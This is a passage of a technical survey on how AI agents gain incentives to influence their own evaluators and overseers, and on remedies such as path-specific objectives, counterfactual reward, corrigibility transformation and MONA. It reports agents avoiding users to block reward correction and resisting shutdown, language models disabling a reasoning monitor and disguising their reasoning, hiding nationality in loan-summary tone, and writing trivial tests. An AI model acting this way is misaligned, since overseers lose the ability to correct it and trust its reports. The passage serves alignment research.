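The error-prone agent sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When it next makes a decision, the person is already in the river, so it takes the short way and collects the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, because the harm has already happened and taking the long way would only add to the loss. An agent that ignored the change would do worse on the corrected reward. In the office, an AI of this kind would likewise adapt to whichever head the board appointed, even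 if its own work had influenced the appointment.

The agent's average reward also rises from 1 to 1.43 because of its accidents, so anyone watching only that number would think the errors were an improvement. The path-specific score doesn't penalize barging itself either. With these payoffs and no penalty for delay, barging and then taking the long way would also score 1. The method removes the agent's reason to push the person without giving it a reason to be careful around him. In this example, that matters only when the agent makes an error or has to choose between actions with equal scores.

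### Recommendations and drifting tastes

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and get a reward of 1 for each click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, which makes them more likely to appear in later samples. All users also become more interested in the types of article they see.

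The networks learn from the clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful. A system can do well in this selection by attracting predictable users and making their tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change what people like. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which systems survive.

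They tried all three ways of filling in the preferences. The fixed state was the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline was the preferences users would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

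By the end of training, preferences had moved less from their starting point under all three variants than under the ordinary objective. The three performed similarly, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, as intended. The extra calculation increased training time by less than 15%. An earlier remedy, which moves the systems between groups of users at every step, looked better at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the systems more accurate and increased the drift in preferences.

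Preferences still drifted under every variant, and even with random recommendations, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Accurate recommendations increase the drift because they show users the same topics repeatedly. The researchers built this instability into the simulation, so the method could remove only the drift that came from the incentive.

The recommender experiment has no equivalent of the corrected reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that, as designers, they do not really know how a recommender should treat users' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that preferences changed less, but not that users were better off.

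### When influence is the useful part

Cutting a causal path removes an agent's good reasons for using it as well as its bad ones. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this in two small signalling games. In the first, a player who is strong nine times out of ten chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is therefore always to defend, which deceives the opponent whenever the player is weak. When the researchers cut the path from the player's action to the opponent's decision during training, the player learned to retreat when weak.

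In the second game, only one player can see a number, and it scores only if its signal leads the other player to bet in a particular way. Usually that means betting on the true number, but occasionally a wrong bet scores more. With the path cut, the first player scored nothing whatever it signalled, so it learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with "shielding", which checks each candidate policy for deception and replaces deceptive ones with a safe policy. Shielding reached the best honest policy in both games. However, the games were simple enough for the program to check every possible situation, and the other player's strategy was fixed.

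The same problem would arise if the board asked the AI for an honest assessment of Ana's and Ben's work. If a good assessment earned the AI reward only by leading to a better appointment, cutting that path would leave the AI with no reason to answer well. The designers would have to reward accuracy separately, for example by having someone compare the assessment with the project files.

### What experiments cannot measure

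The scores in the office example required only ordinary experiments. A designer could measure the task value of each action, Ana's chance under equal help, and the reward under each head, then combine them. Path-specific effects are often much harder to measure, because the same intermediate result is part of both a permitted path and a blocked one.

Suppose the board judges Ana by whether her project succeeds (Q), and the new head's evaluations also depend on Q. The cross marks the arrow that the designer has cut.

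```
X ───► Q ─────────────► R
       │                ▲
       └──╳──► A ───────┘
```

To score the action of favouring Ana, the designer needs two values of Q for the same project, even though the project can be run only one way. The later reward should depend on how the project goes when the AI favours it, while the appointment should depend on how it would have gone with equal help.

To see why repeated trials don't help, suppose Ana gets the post if and only if her project succeeds. The later reward is 10 if she is head and the project succeeded, and 4 otherwise. In trials, projects like hers succeed a third of the time with equal help and two thirds of the time when the AI favours them. Two different worlds could produce these figures, each with three equally common kinds of project.

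| | First kind succeeds | Second kind succeeds | Third kind succeeds | Later reward in the path-specific score for favouring Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | With either action | Only if favoured | Never | 6 |
| World 2 | Only with equal help | Only if favoured | Only if favoured | 4 |

The score includes the higher reward only for projects that would succeed both ways. In world 1, a third of projects would, so the score is 4 + 6 × 1/3 = 6. In world 2, none would, so the score is 4. Every experiment on the AI's action, the project's outcome or the appointment would give the same results in both worlds.

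This example follows a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. They call a variable like Q a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if the action had different values along different paths. A variable is a recanting witness if a permitted path leads to it from the action, and both a permitted and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. Experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect if the graph contains a recanting witness, but they can if it contains none and no hidden common causes link the variables.

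Farquhar and colleagues state this condition the wrong way round, apparently through a stray "no". They write that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. The original theorems state the opposite. The sentence also contradicts the next example in the 2022 paper, where such a variable is used to explain why the effects cannot be identified.

The first office diagram has no recanting witness because the cut arrow starts at the action itself. Once an AI acts over several steps, a recanting witness is very likely to appear. For example, this month's results affect both next month's rewards and what the board thinks of Ana.

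The designer can settle the answer by making further assumptions. If he assumes that extra help never turns a success into a failure, world 2 is impossible and the later reward is 6. If he assumes instead that a project's outcomes under the two actions are independent, the project succeeds under both with probability 2/9, and the later reward is about 5.3. Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem. In the office, the problem would disappear if the later reward were the sum of one amount that depends on the project and another that depends on the head, because the designer could then measure each part separately. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by using a simulator, which lets them rerun the same case with a different action. The answer then depends on how accurately the simulator models what would have happened.

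Experiments can measure some counterfactuals that researchers in 2005 believed they could not. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, consider auditors who suspect that an automated camera system issues speeding tickets partly because of a car's colour. Colour may also affect speed, since other drivers may react differently to a red car. The auditors can separate these two effects, and so measure a nested counterfactual directly, by editing the car's colour in the footage. This changes the system's input but not the car's real colour or how anyone reacted to it on the road.

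A designer could try something similar in a trial with a mock board by changing the project result that its members read. This would show how they respond to a reported success or failure, regardless of the actual result. It would not show how this particular project would have gone under equal help, because each case can go through the same causal process only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that counterfactuals of this kind remain unidentifiable even with data from every such experiment, unless one makes further assumptions about how the variables depend on each other.

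But the designer doesn't always need an exact score. With the success rates above, the share of projects that would succeed both ways must be between 0 and 1/3, so the later reward for favouring Ana is between 4 and 6. The later reward for equal help is exactly 6, because the real action and the default are the same. So the designer can be sure that favouring Ana earns no more later reward than equal help, without knowing which of the two worlds the office is in.

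## Scoring by a frozen or hypothetical evaluator

The AI in the office gains from Ana's appointment only because her evaluations will set its later reward. A designer can change whose judgement sets that reward, rather than cutting causal paths. The evaluator could be today's head, the head there would have been if the AI had acted differently, or someone who judges each step before seeing its results. Researchers designed these methods for software evaluators, or for one person whose mind may change. Some guarantees fail when the evaluator is an official whom a board can replace.

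### Judging future work by today's standards

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximise reward, adds up the rewards it will actually receive. If S₂ is the state of the world at time 2 and Θ₂ is the reward function in force then, its total is

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

This agent can gain by improving the world or by making the reward function more generous. *Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the second option by scoring every future state with today's function:

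R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) shows that this does not determine whether the agent will leave the reward function alone. If someone changes the function, the agent's later actions will serve the new one, and those actions affect how well the outcome scores under the original. An agent that takes this into account when planning is "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, which means pursuing one goal now and a conflicting one later. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would always pursue its current goal.

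In one example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent switches on rewards for both objects and collects everything. The TI-considering agent avoids the user to prevent the correction, and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function along the way and it collects diamonds.

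Now suppose the designers of the office AI freeze the departing head's standards. By those standards, the AI's later work is worth 8 if it carries out careful audits and 3 if it writes quick reports. Ana would order audits, and Ben would order reports.

| Action | Task value | Total if the AI foresees the change | Total if the AI ignores the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 6 | 11.5 | 14 |
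| Favour Ana's project | 5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Work on Ben's project | 7 | 11.0 | 15 |

The AI that foresees the change favours Ana, although her evaluations no longer earn it anything. It would do even better if it could persuade the departing head to stay. With the same task value of 5, the audits would then be certain and the total would be 13. The AI that ignores the change works on Ben's project and has no preference about who wins.

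That indifference depends on two assumptions. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and *state-based*, meaning that rewards don't depend on which function is in force. A file of code on a secure computer may come close to meeting both. The first assumption fails for a head of office, who also affects the world by hiring staff and arguing for budgets. Suppose Ana would bring in funding worth 4 by the departing head's standards, whatever work the AI did. The totals in the last column then become 16, 16.6 and 15.8, and the TI-ignoring AI favours Ana too. The second assumption fails if the departing head cares who takes over, as many do.

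Ignoring the change also leads to poor planning. The AI might begin a year-long audit that Ben, the likely winner, is sure to cancel. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. With a human overseer, an AI built to protect the current standards would resist a lawful successor as well as a usurper. Designers may also get either design without choosing it. Q-learning, which values each action by assuming the best available actions will follow, may naturally ignore such changes. Some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that uses the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally account for them.

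### Rigging the choice of judge

A frozen evaluator cannot learn, so if the departing head's standards are wrong, the AI's score will stay wrong. The AI could instead learn what people want while it works, but then its own actions may affect what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking and is choosing its career by choosing whom to ask, much as the office AI chooses its standards by influencing who becomes head.

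Armstrong and his co-authors describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule that links each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

The environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in. For example, if the child's parents always agree, asking either one just reveals a fact about the environment.

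A weaker property is that the agent cannot push the result in a chosen direction on average. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point partway through the history. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of each answer whomever it asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

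Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function keeps its 50% probability, but the agent gains from the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

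The office appointment is riggable, since the AI's choice of project changes Ana's chance. It also shows the strangest symptom of rigging that Armstrong and colleagues identify, in which an agent gives up reward by the standards of every possible evaluator. In the original example, working on Ben's project is worth 17 by Ana's standards and 11 by Ben's, while favouring Ana is worth 15 and 9. The AI still favours Ana, because she scores both options higher than Ben does and favouring her makes her more likely to be the evaluator. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions produces this behaviour.

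The chess example has a counterpart here. Suppose Ana is an expert on audits and Ben on software, next year's main task is equally likely to be in either field, and the board plans to appoint the matching expert. If an AI got the board to appoint the other candidate each time, each would still have a 50% chance of being appointed, but the AI's judge would always be the one less able to find its mistakes. Someone who checked only each candidate's overall chance would miss this.

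#### The evaluator there would have been

*Counterfactual reward* makes any such learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a safe default policy and score the AI by the reward function that would have resulted from that policy. For example, an AI told to maximise whatever reward function somebody puts in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction refers instead to what that person *would have* written had nobody switched the AI on, forging the reward function doesn't help the AI.

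Armstrong's team tested it on a grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father stood one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. They trained both kinds of agent 1,000 times in each setting.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate of its reward | Ordinary agent's correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
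|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would answer but walked to her anyway, because her answer counted only once it had visited her. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money, because the money counted for half its value until the agent asked a parent, and either parent's answer would have reduced that to nothing. An office AI with this fault might delay a handover to a head if it expected less reward under that head's standards.

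A counterfactual agent has no reason to tamper with the real evaluator, but it gains a reason to find out what the hypothetical evaluator would have wanted. Everitt's team point out that it might seek this information in unacceptable ways, such as interrogating the user.

With a human evaluator, the hypothetical judge can be someone who doesn't hold the post. Suppose the default is equal help, but the AI works on Ben's project and Ben wins. In the earlier model of the board, this means that L, which stands for all other factors, was at least 0.2. With equal help, Ben would have needed L to be at least 0.5. Given that L is at least 0.2, the probability of this is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The AI should therefore give Ana's standards a weight of 37.5%, even though the board has appointed Ben. A path-specific objective can avoid this by starting each new decision from the head actually in post.

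The software version has the same problem: an agent may ignore a real correction because nobody would have made it under the default policy. Everitt and his co-authors suggest letting users replace the learning process itself and making the agent plan as if they never will. In the office, the board would need a similar power to tell the AI to stop consulting its hypothetical head.

Armstrong and his co-authors warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Appointing a new evaluator is such a modification. To make the succession strictly uninfluenceable, designers would have to fix the rule for identifying future evaluators before the AI started work, and ensure that nothing the AI did could affect whom the rule selected.

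### Accepting corrections without trying to prevent them

The office AI that foresaw a change of standards would have obeyed Ben, but it worked to prevent his appointment. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) offers a way to remove this incentive from nearly any goal. An "update" is a change to the AI's goal that arrives through a designated channel, and shutdown counts as one. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if knowing that no update would ever take effect would not change the AI's best actions.

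Simple rules don't achieve this. Suppose an AI must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. If the AI can refuse shutdown, it crosses the tile and refuses any request. If it can't refuse, it detours to press the button. If it earns a large reward for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request arrives. Hudson's construction has four steps.

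1. Give the AI a free option to refuse updates, so that every action has a version that refuses and a version that accepts.
2. Predict how much each action would earn under the original goal if the AI refused.
3. Pay that amount at once for either version, plus a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. Give the AI no other reward, and make it *myopic*, so that it chooses each action only for the immediate payment.

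If Q(a, refuse) is the prediction for action a, the new rewards are Q(a, refuse) for refusing and Q(a, refuse) + δ for accepting. The option to refuse removes any reason to press the button, since pressing it would achieve the same thing as refusing, but at a loss. The bonus δ then makes the AI accept.

The office example with audits and reports works the same way. The update is now the new head's instruction about which work to do, and δ is 1.

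| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help both equally | 14 | 11.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Favour Ana's project | 13 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 |
| Work on Ben's project | 15 | 11.0 | 15 | 16 |

With the original goal, the AI works on Ben's project and then refuses his instructions. If the designers only forbid refusal, it favours Ana. With the new goal, it works on Ben's project and follows his instructions.

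Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible whenever the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to its own survival. An AI with the new goal also performs as well as one with the original until an update arrives, as long as people don't treat the AI differently because of its goal. The AI receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't increase the reward by tampering with how it is calculated.

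#### Experiments on shutdown and monitoring

In a grid experiment with 64 training runs for each method, two tiles each had a 90% chance of causing shutdown. The agent was supposed to disable one and respect the other, the designated channel. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, compared with 6% for an ordinary agent and 9% for one with a large shutdown reward. An agent that could not refuse never accepted a shutdown, and disabled the designated tile in 62.5% of runs.

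Another experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was, and ordinary agents in about 5%. A large reward for updates worked nearly as well where fruit was plentiful (96%), but less well where it was scarce (74%). Agents that could not refuse an update learned to avoid triggering one, mostly staying away from supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, they picked about 0.3 pieces of supervised fruit per test, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents.

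Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. On average, the models switched off the monitor 73% of the time when they could. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

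This is weak evidence for the theory, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that simply followed instructions would produce the first result. The prompt also dropped an earlier instruction not to get caught, which could explain the second result. The grid experiments are better evidence, since those agents learned from the transformed rewards.

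#### Accepting instructions from an overseer the AI helped to choose

The transformation removes the AI's incentive to prevent updates but can leave its incentive to choose who sends them. In the original office example, the AI's goal includes the new head's evaluations, and refusing updates to that goal would not make Ben's evaluations more generous. The transformed AI therefore still favours Ana, and then accepts every instruction she gives. It meets Hudson's definition of corrigibility even though it has helped to choose its overseer for its own benefit.

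One could extend the method by treating a change of head as an update and predicting each action's value as if the AI could keep the present head without giving anything up. But the prediction would have to cover everything that a new head changes, including budgets and staff. Hudson leaves open who should be allowed to send updates, and suggests that regulation, oversight bodies or commitments by developers could settle it.

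The method also gives no protection when the AI can prevent an update without giving anything up. If two projects are equally valuable and one of them would keep a strict candidate from getting the post, the transformed AI has no reason to avoid that one. Hudson recommends ensuring that disrupting the update channels requires at least a slight sacrifice, which is easier to do for a shutdown switch than for a person's career.

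### Approval one step at a time

Hudson's method relies on the AI's own predictions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on a person's. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, has the AI choose each step to maximise

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, given without seeing the outcome. The AI can therefore follow long plans, but only if the overseer can tell why each step is useful. Each step earns no credit for what later evaluators think, even though the evaluator isn't frozen.

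Farquhar and colleagues use the same graphical rule for instrumental control incentives to prove that the AI has no such incentive on any state or reward after the current step. It does have an incentive to control the approval itself, so it may gain by making a bad step look good.

The MONA paper tests its method on tasks where an early step can corrupt a later evaluation. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate high-quality tests. This result held over ten training runs of each method.

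Another task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and criticised an English teacher's identical ones. The monitor detected almost none of this, and its average penalties were below 0.002 out of 1. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on the form did not affect its decisions.

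In a third test, an agent on a grid was rewarded for pushing boxes into a hole and could collect the reward twice by blocking a camera with one box. Agents trained to plan many steps ahead did this, but the fully myopic agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast and began to test approval from learned models instead of a fixed formula.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar's team had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based the approval for each summary on how well that decision turned out. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Freezing the evaluator is not enough if the score still depends on what the evaluator does after the AI has influenced it.

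The present head must therefore approve or reject each of the office AI's steps before the board decides. If the new head's appraisal counted towards earlier work, the old incentive would return. The steps must also be short enough, because myopia makes no difference if one step covers the whole period up to the new head's first evaluation.

The question the approver answers is just as important. If the present head accurately estimates how much later reward each action will bring, adding those estimates to the task values gives the original AI's totals, and the AI favours Ana again. Farquhar and his co-authors describe a similar failure in which the overseer uses a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing the reason for the prediction.

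Even a head who understands the situation may have a favourite. If he approves only for the value of the work, the AI works on Ben's project. If he adds more than 2 points of approval for favouring Ana, the AI favours her. MONA would then take the choice of successor away from the AI but give much of it to the current head, even though it belongs to the board. A designer could have the board, or someone else with no stake in the outcome, approve any work likely to affect the contest.

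The method also gives up plans that are good for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and his co-authors mention that MONA would probably not have learned the move with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts in 2016. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

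The most systematic comparison, by Carroll and colleagues, considers a single person whose preferences an AI can change. They model the person's "cognitive state", which changes over time and affects how much reward the person would give the same event. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the AI maximises the total score, judging each step by Bob's standards at the time, it converts him whenever it plans for more than two steps.

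They compare eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. All eight are defined for one person's successive states of mind, but they can also be applied to the successive heads of an office.

| Objective | Whose standards would count in the office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Whoever is head at the time | Rewards the AI for getting an easier judge |
| Final reward | The last head | Ignores all earlier objections to the AI's influence |
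| Initial reward | Today's head | Can lock in today's standards, or favour a move away from them |
| Natural-shifts reward | The heads there would have been without the AI | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Whoever is head, if the AI leaves the succession unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Today's head, for the present step only | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence pays at once |
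| Privileged reward | One fixed standard, such as a charter | Somebody must choose the standard, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every possible head | Often allows only inaction |

Scoring an AI by initial reward can still give it a reason to change the evaluator, which is surprising because freezing the evaluator seems to remove any such reason. Their counterexample is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, turning him into someone who rejects that ambition. Similarly, a departing head might value a result that only a very different successor could deliver. An AI scored by the departing head's standards would then have reason to help that successor win.

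Myopia has a comparable problem. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and damages trust later, so only an AI that looks further ahead has reason to avoid it. Carroll and his co-authors conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the AI's reward, but it also makes the AI take their delayed downsides into account.

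ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. Among the acceptable policies, it chooses one that no other beats under all of those reward functions. If equal help stands in for inaction in the original office example, working on Ben's project passes, since the work scores 1 point higher by both candidates' standards. But if Ana's standards also count her own promotion, she will object to anything that lowers her chance of promotion and Ben will object to anything that raises it, so only equal help is left.

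Each of the eight objectives therefore either permits unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Carroll's team see no way to avoid choosing between adding value only where everybody agrees and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They also show that the mathematics may not settle which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers can represent Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories or a change that most people would welcome.

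Later work has mostly tried to specify which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. For example, a preference formed after considering all the information has a better claim to be followed than an earlier, hastier one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the distinction using meta-preferences, a person's preferences about how their own preferences may change. The AI maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that respect those meta-preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population rather than one user, and studies how alignment interacts with changing norms and social network structure.

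Institutions already have something like meta-preferences in their written rules about who may appoint an overseer and how. These rules make it easier to tell which head is legitimate than to tell which of Bob's two states of mind is. They help less in judging the AI's part in the outcome, because the board follows the same procedure whether it promotes Ana after months of equal help from the AI or after months in which the AI favoured her project.

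## Influence that remains, and penalties on it

The office AI has no motive to influence the appointment, but it still cuts Ana's chance from 0.5 to 0.2 by working on Ben's project. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a more troubling case, in which the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise him. A recommender scored only on his interest will radicalise him even if it has no motive to do so.

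In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman gave an example in which such influence takes exactly the form that the designers had tried to prevent, rather than haphazardly helping sometimes Ana and sometimes Ben.

### Swords, maces and linked beliefs

They were criticising Carey and colleagues' proposed remedy for recommenders that gain clicks by changing users' opinions. The remedy scores the recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so changing those opinions does not raise its score.

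In Armstrong and Gorman's example, an AI picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and is scored on how much the players then spend on weapons. It can raise spending by matching a novice with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The novice loses, credits the weapon for the stronger player's win, and buys one. To prevent this, the designers require the AI to predict spending as if the novice's ranking of the weapons were the same as before the match.

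This works in some cases. Suppose the game sells a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better, and the novice knows this. He learns that swords are useful whichever one he loses to. With his original ranking inserted, the AI predicts that he will buy the cheaper one whoever he plays, so it gains nothing from an opponent with the flashy sword.

The flashy sword could instead be a flashy mace, which is as good as the longsword but needs different skills. A novice who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces and starts learning to use one. The designers have protected his ranking, but the loss still changes what he knows.

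| Opponent's weapon | What the novice learns to use | His ranking | What he buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equally good | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace, with the original ranking inserted | Mace | Equally good | Never observed |

To score the mace-carrying opponent, the AI needs the last row, which describes a kind of novice missing from its data. Two rules fit the other rows equally well because knowledge has become a proxy for the ranking. If purchases follow the ranking, the novice buys the longsword and the protection works. If they follow knowledge, he buys the mace, and the AI sends novices against mace-carriers just as it did before.

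More data may not solve the problem, because players whose knowledge changes while their ranking stays the same are rare and probably unlike most players. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI might then choose everybody's opponents based on what artists do. They also expect learned predictors to make errors that favour manipulation, because the usual results of a manipulative action also tend to occur with high spending.

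Carey and his co-authors had already warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as its proxy. For the recommender, they suggested training a click predictor on data from users who had each seen only one post, so that the data would contain no effects of earlier posts. This would leave the predictor much less data to learn from.

The office AI could fail in the same way. Suppose the office names one project its flagship each year, and the board has always appointed the flagship's leader as head. The later reward depends on who is head, but the AI can't tell this from the records, since they don't separate the effect of the head from the effect of the flagship. Let *w* be the share of the 6-point gap between the two rewards that the AI's predictor wrongly attributes to the flagship. With the appointment protected, the scores are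 13 for equal help, 12 + 2.4*w* for favouring Ana and 14 − 1.8*w* for working on Ben's project. The AI therefore favours Ana whenever *w* is above about 0.48.

The behavioural test for intention would not detect this. If an experimenter told the AI that the board had already chosen Ana, an AI with *w* = 1 would still favour her project to make it the flagship. It would seem not to care about the appointment, although it makes the same choice as an AI that does care.

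### A side effect or something worse?

Everitt accepted that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He defended the concept as describing the agent's instrumental goals, since controlling a variable can be a means to utility only if the diagram admits the incentive. The 2020 paper called it a "control incentive", and Everitt and colleagues added "instrumental" in 2021 to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

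Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because if the protected variable shares information with an unprotected one, the agent can learn to act as though it were deliberately manipulating the protected one. Everitt agreed that there might be subtleties.

Koen Holtman, who has designed agents that plan in counterfactual models, argued that the method still does some good. In his example, a recommender chooses a sequence of five links, and the user sees each one only after clicking the one before. He clicks a link about cats with probability 0.5. He clicks a first link about pandas with probability 0.4, but doing so makes him like pandas so much that he clicks every later panda link. Five panda links therefore bring an expected 2.0 clicks, and five cat links about 0.97. A recommender that ignores its effect on his opinions assumes he will click each panda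 link he sees with probability 0.4, so it expects only about 0.66 clicks from five of them and shows him cat links instead.

If every post a recommender can show changes opinions, opinions will change whichever one it chooses. Holtman therefore prefers to say that cutting a causal path "suppresses" an incentive rather than removes it.

He also objected that the game's diagram leaves out other routes to higher spending. For example, an opponent who stole all the novice's possessions would force the novice to buy replacements. Designers could protect the novice's knowledge too, and then each further route they identified, but every added protection would make the AI worse at raising spending, until they might as well pick opponents at random.

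Everitt and Armstrong partly address different problems. The graphical result describes an optimal agent in a known causal model, whereas the proxy problem arises when an agent must learn its model from data in which two variables always change together. In the office example, the designers could separate the two variables with a mock board that sometimes appoints the leader of the other project. They could then check whether the AI's predicted reward changes with the head or with the flagship. This test works only for proxies that someone has already thought of.

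### Charging for impact

If influence can survive the loss of its motive, designers can penalise the influence itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the usual form of an impact penalty. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(s, s′),

where r is the task reward, s the state of the world, s′ the baseline state, d a measure of the distance between them and β the weight of the penalty. A well-chosen weight separates needless damage from necessary damage. It should exceed the few seconds an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the value of an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs.

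Carey applies the idea to a single variable W, with baseline value W′. In the notation used here, the objective is

U − λ · δ(W, W′).

An agent that maximises this has the smallest possible impact on W for the level of utility it achieves. Carey illustrates the penalty with a twin diagram, which has one copy of the world for what the agent does and another for the baseline. The office version looks like this:

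```
X  (what the AI does) ─────► A  ─────┐
                             ▲       ▼
                             L    penalty
                             ▼       ▲
x′ (equal help) ───────────► A′ ─────┘
```

Both copies share L, which stands for everything else that affects the board's decision. If the AI favours Ana, it receives the penalty in 40% of cases, but that figure depends on the untestable assumption about L described earlier.

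Comparing Ana's chances instead of individual cases avoids that assumption. For the comparison, Carey suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is Ana's chance under the AI's action and her baseline chance is 0.5, the divergence is

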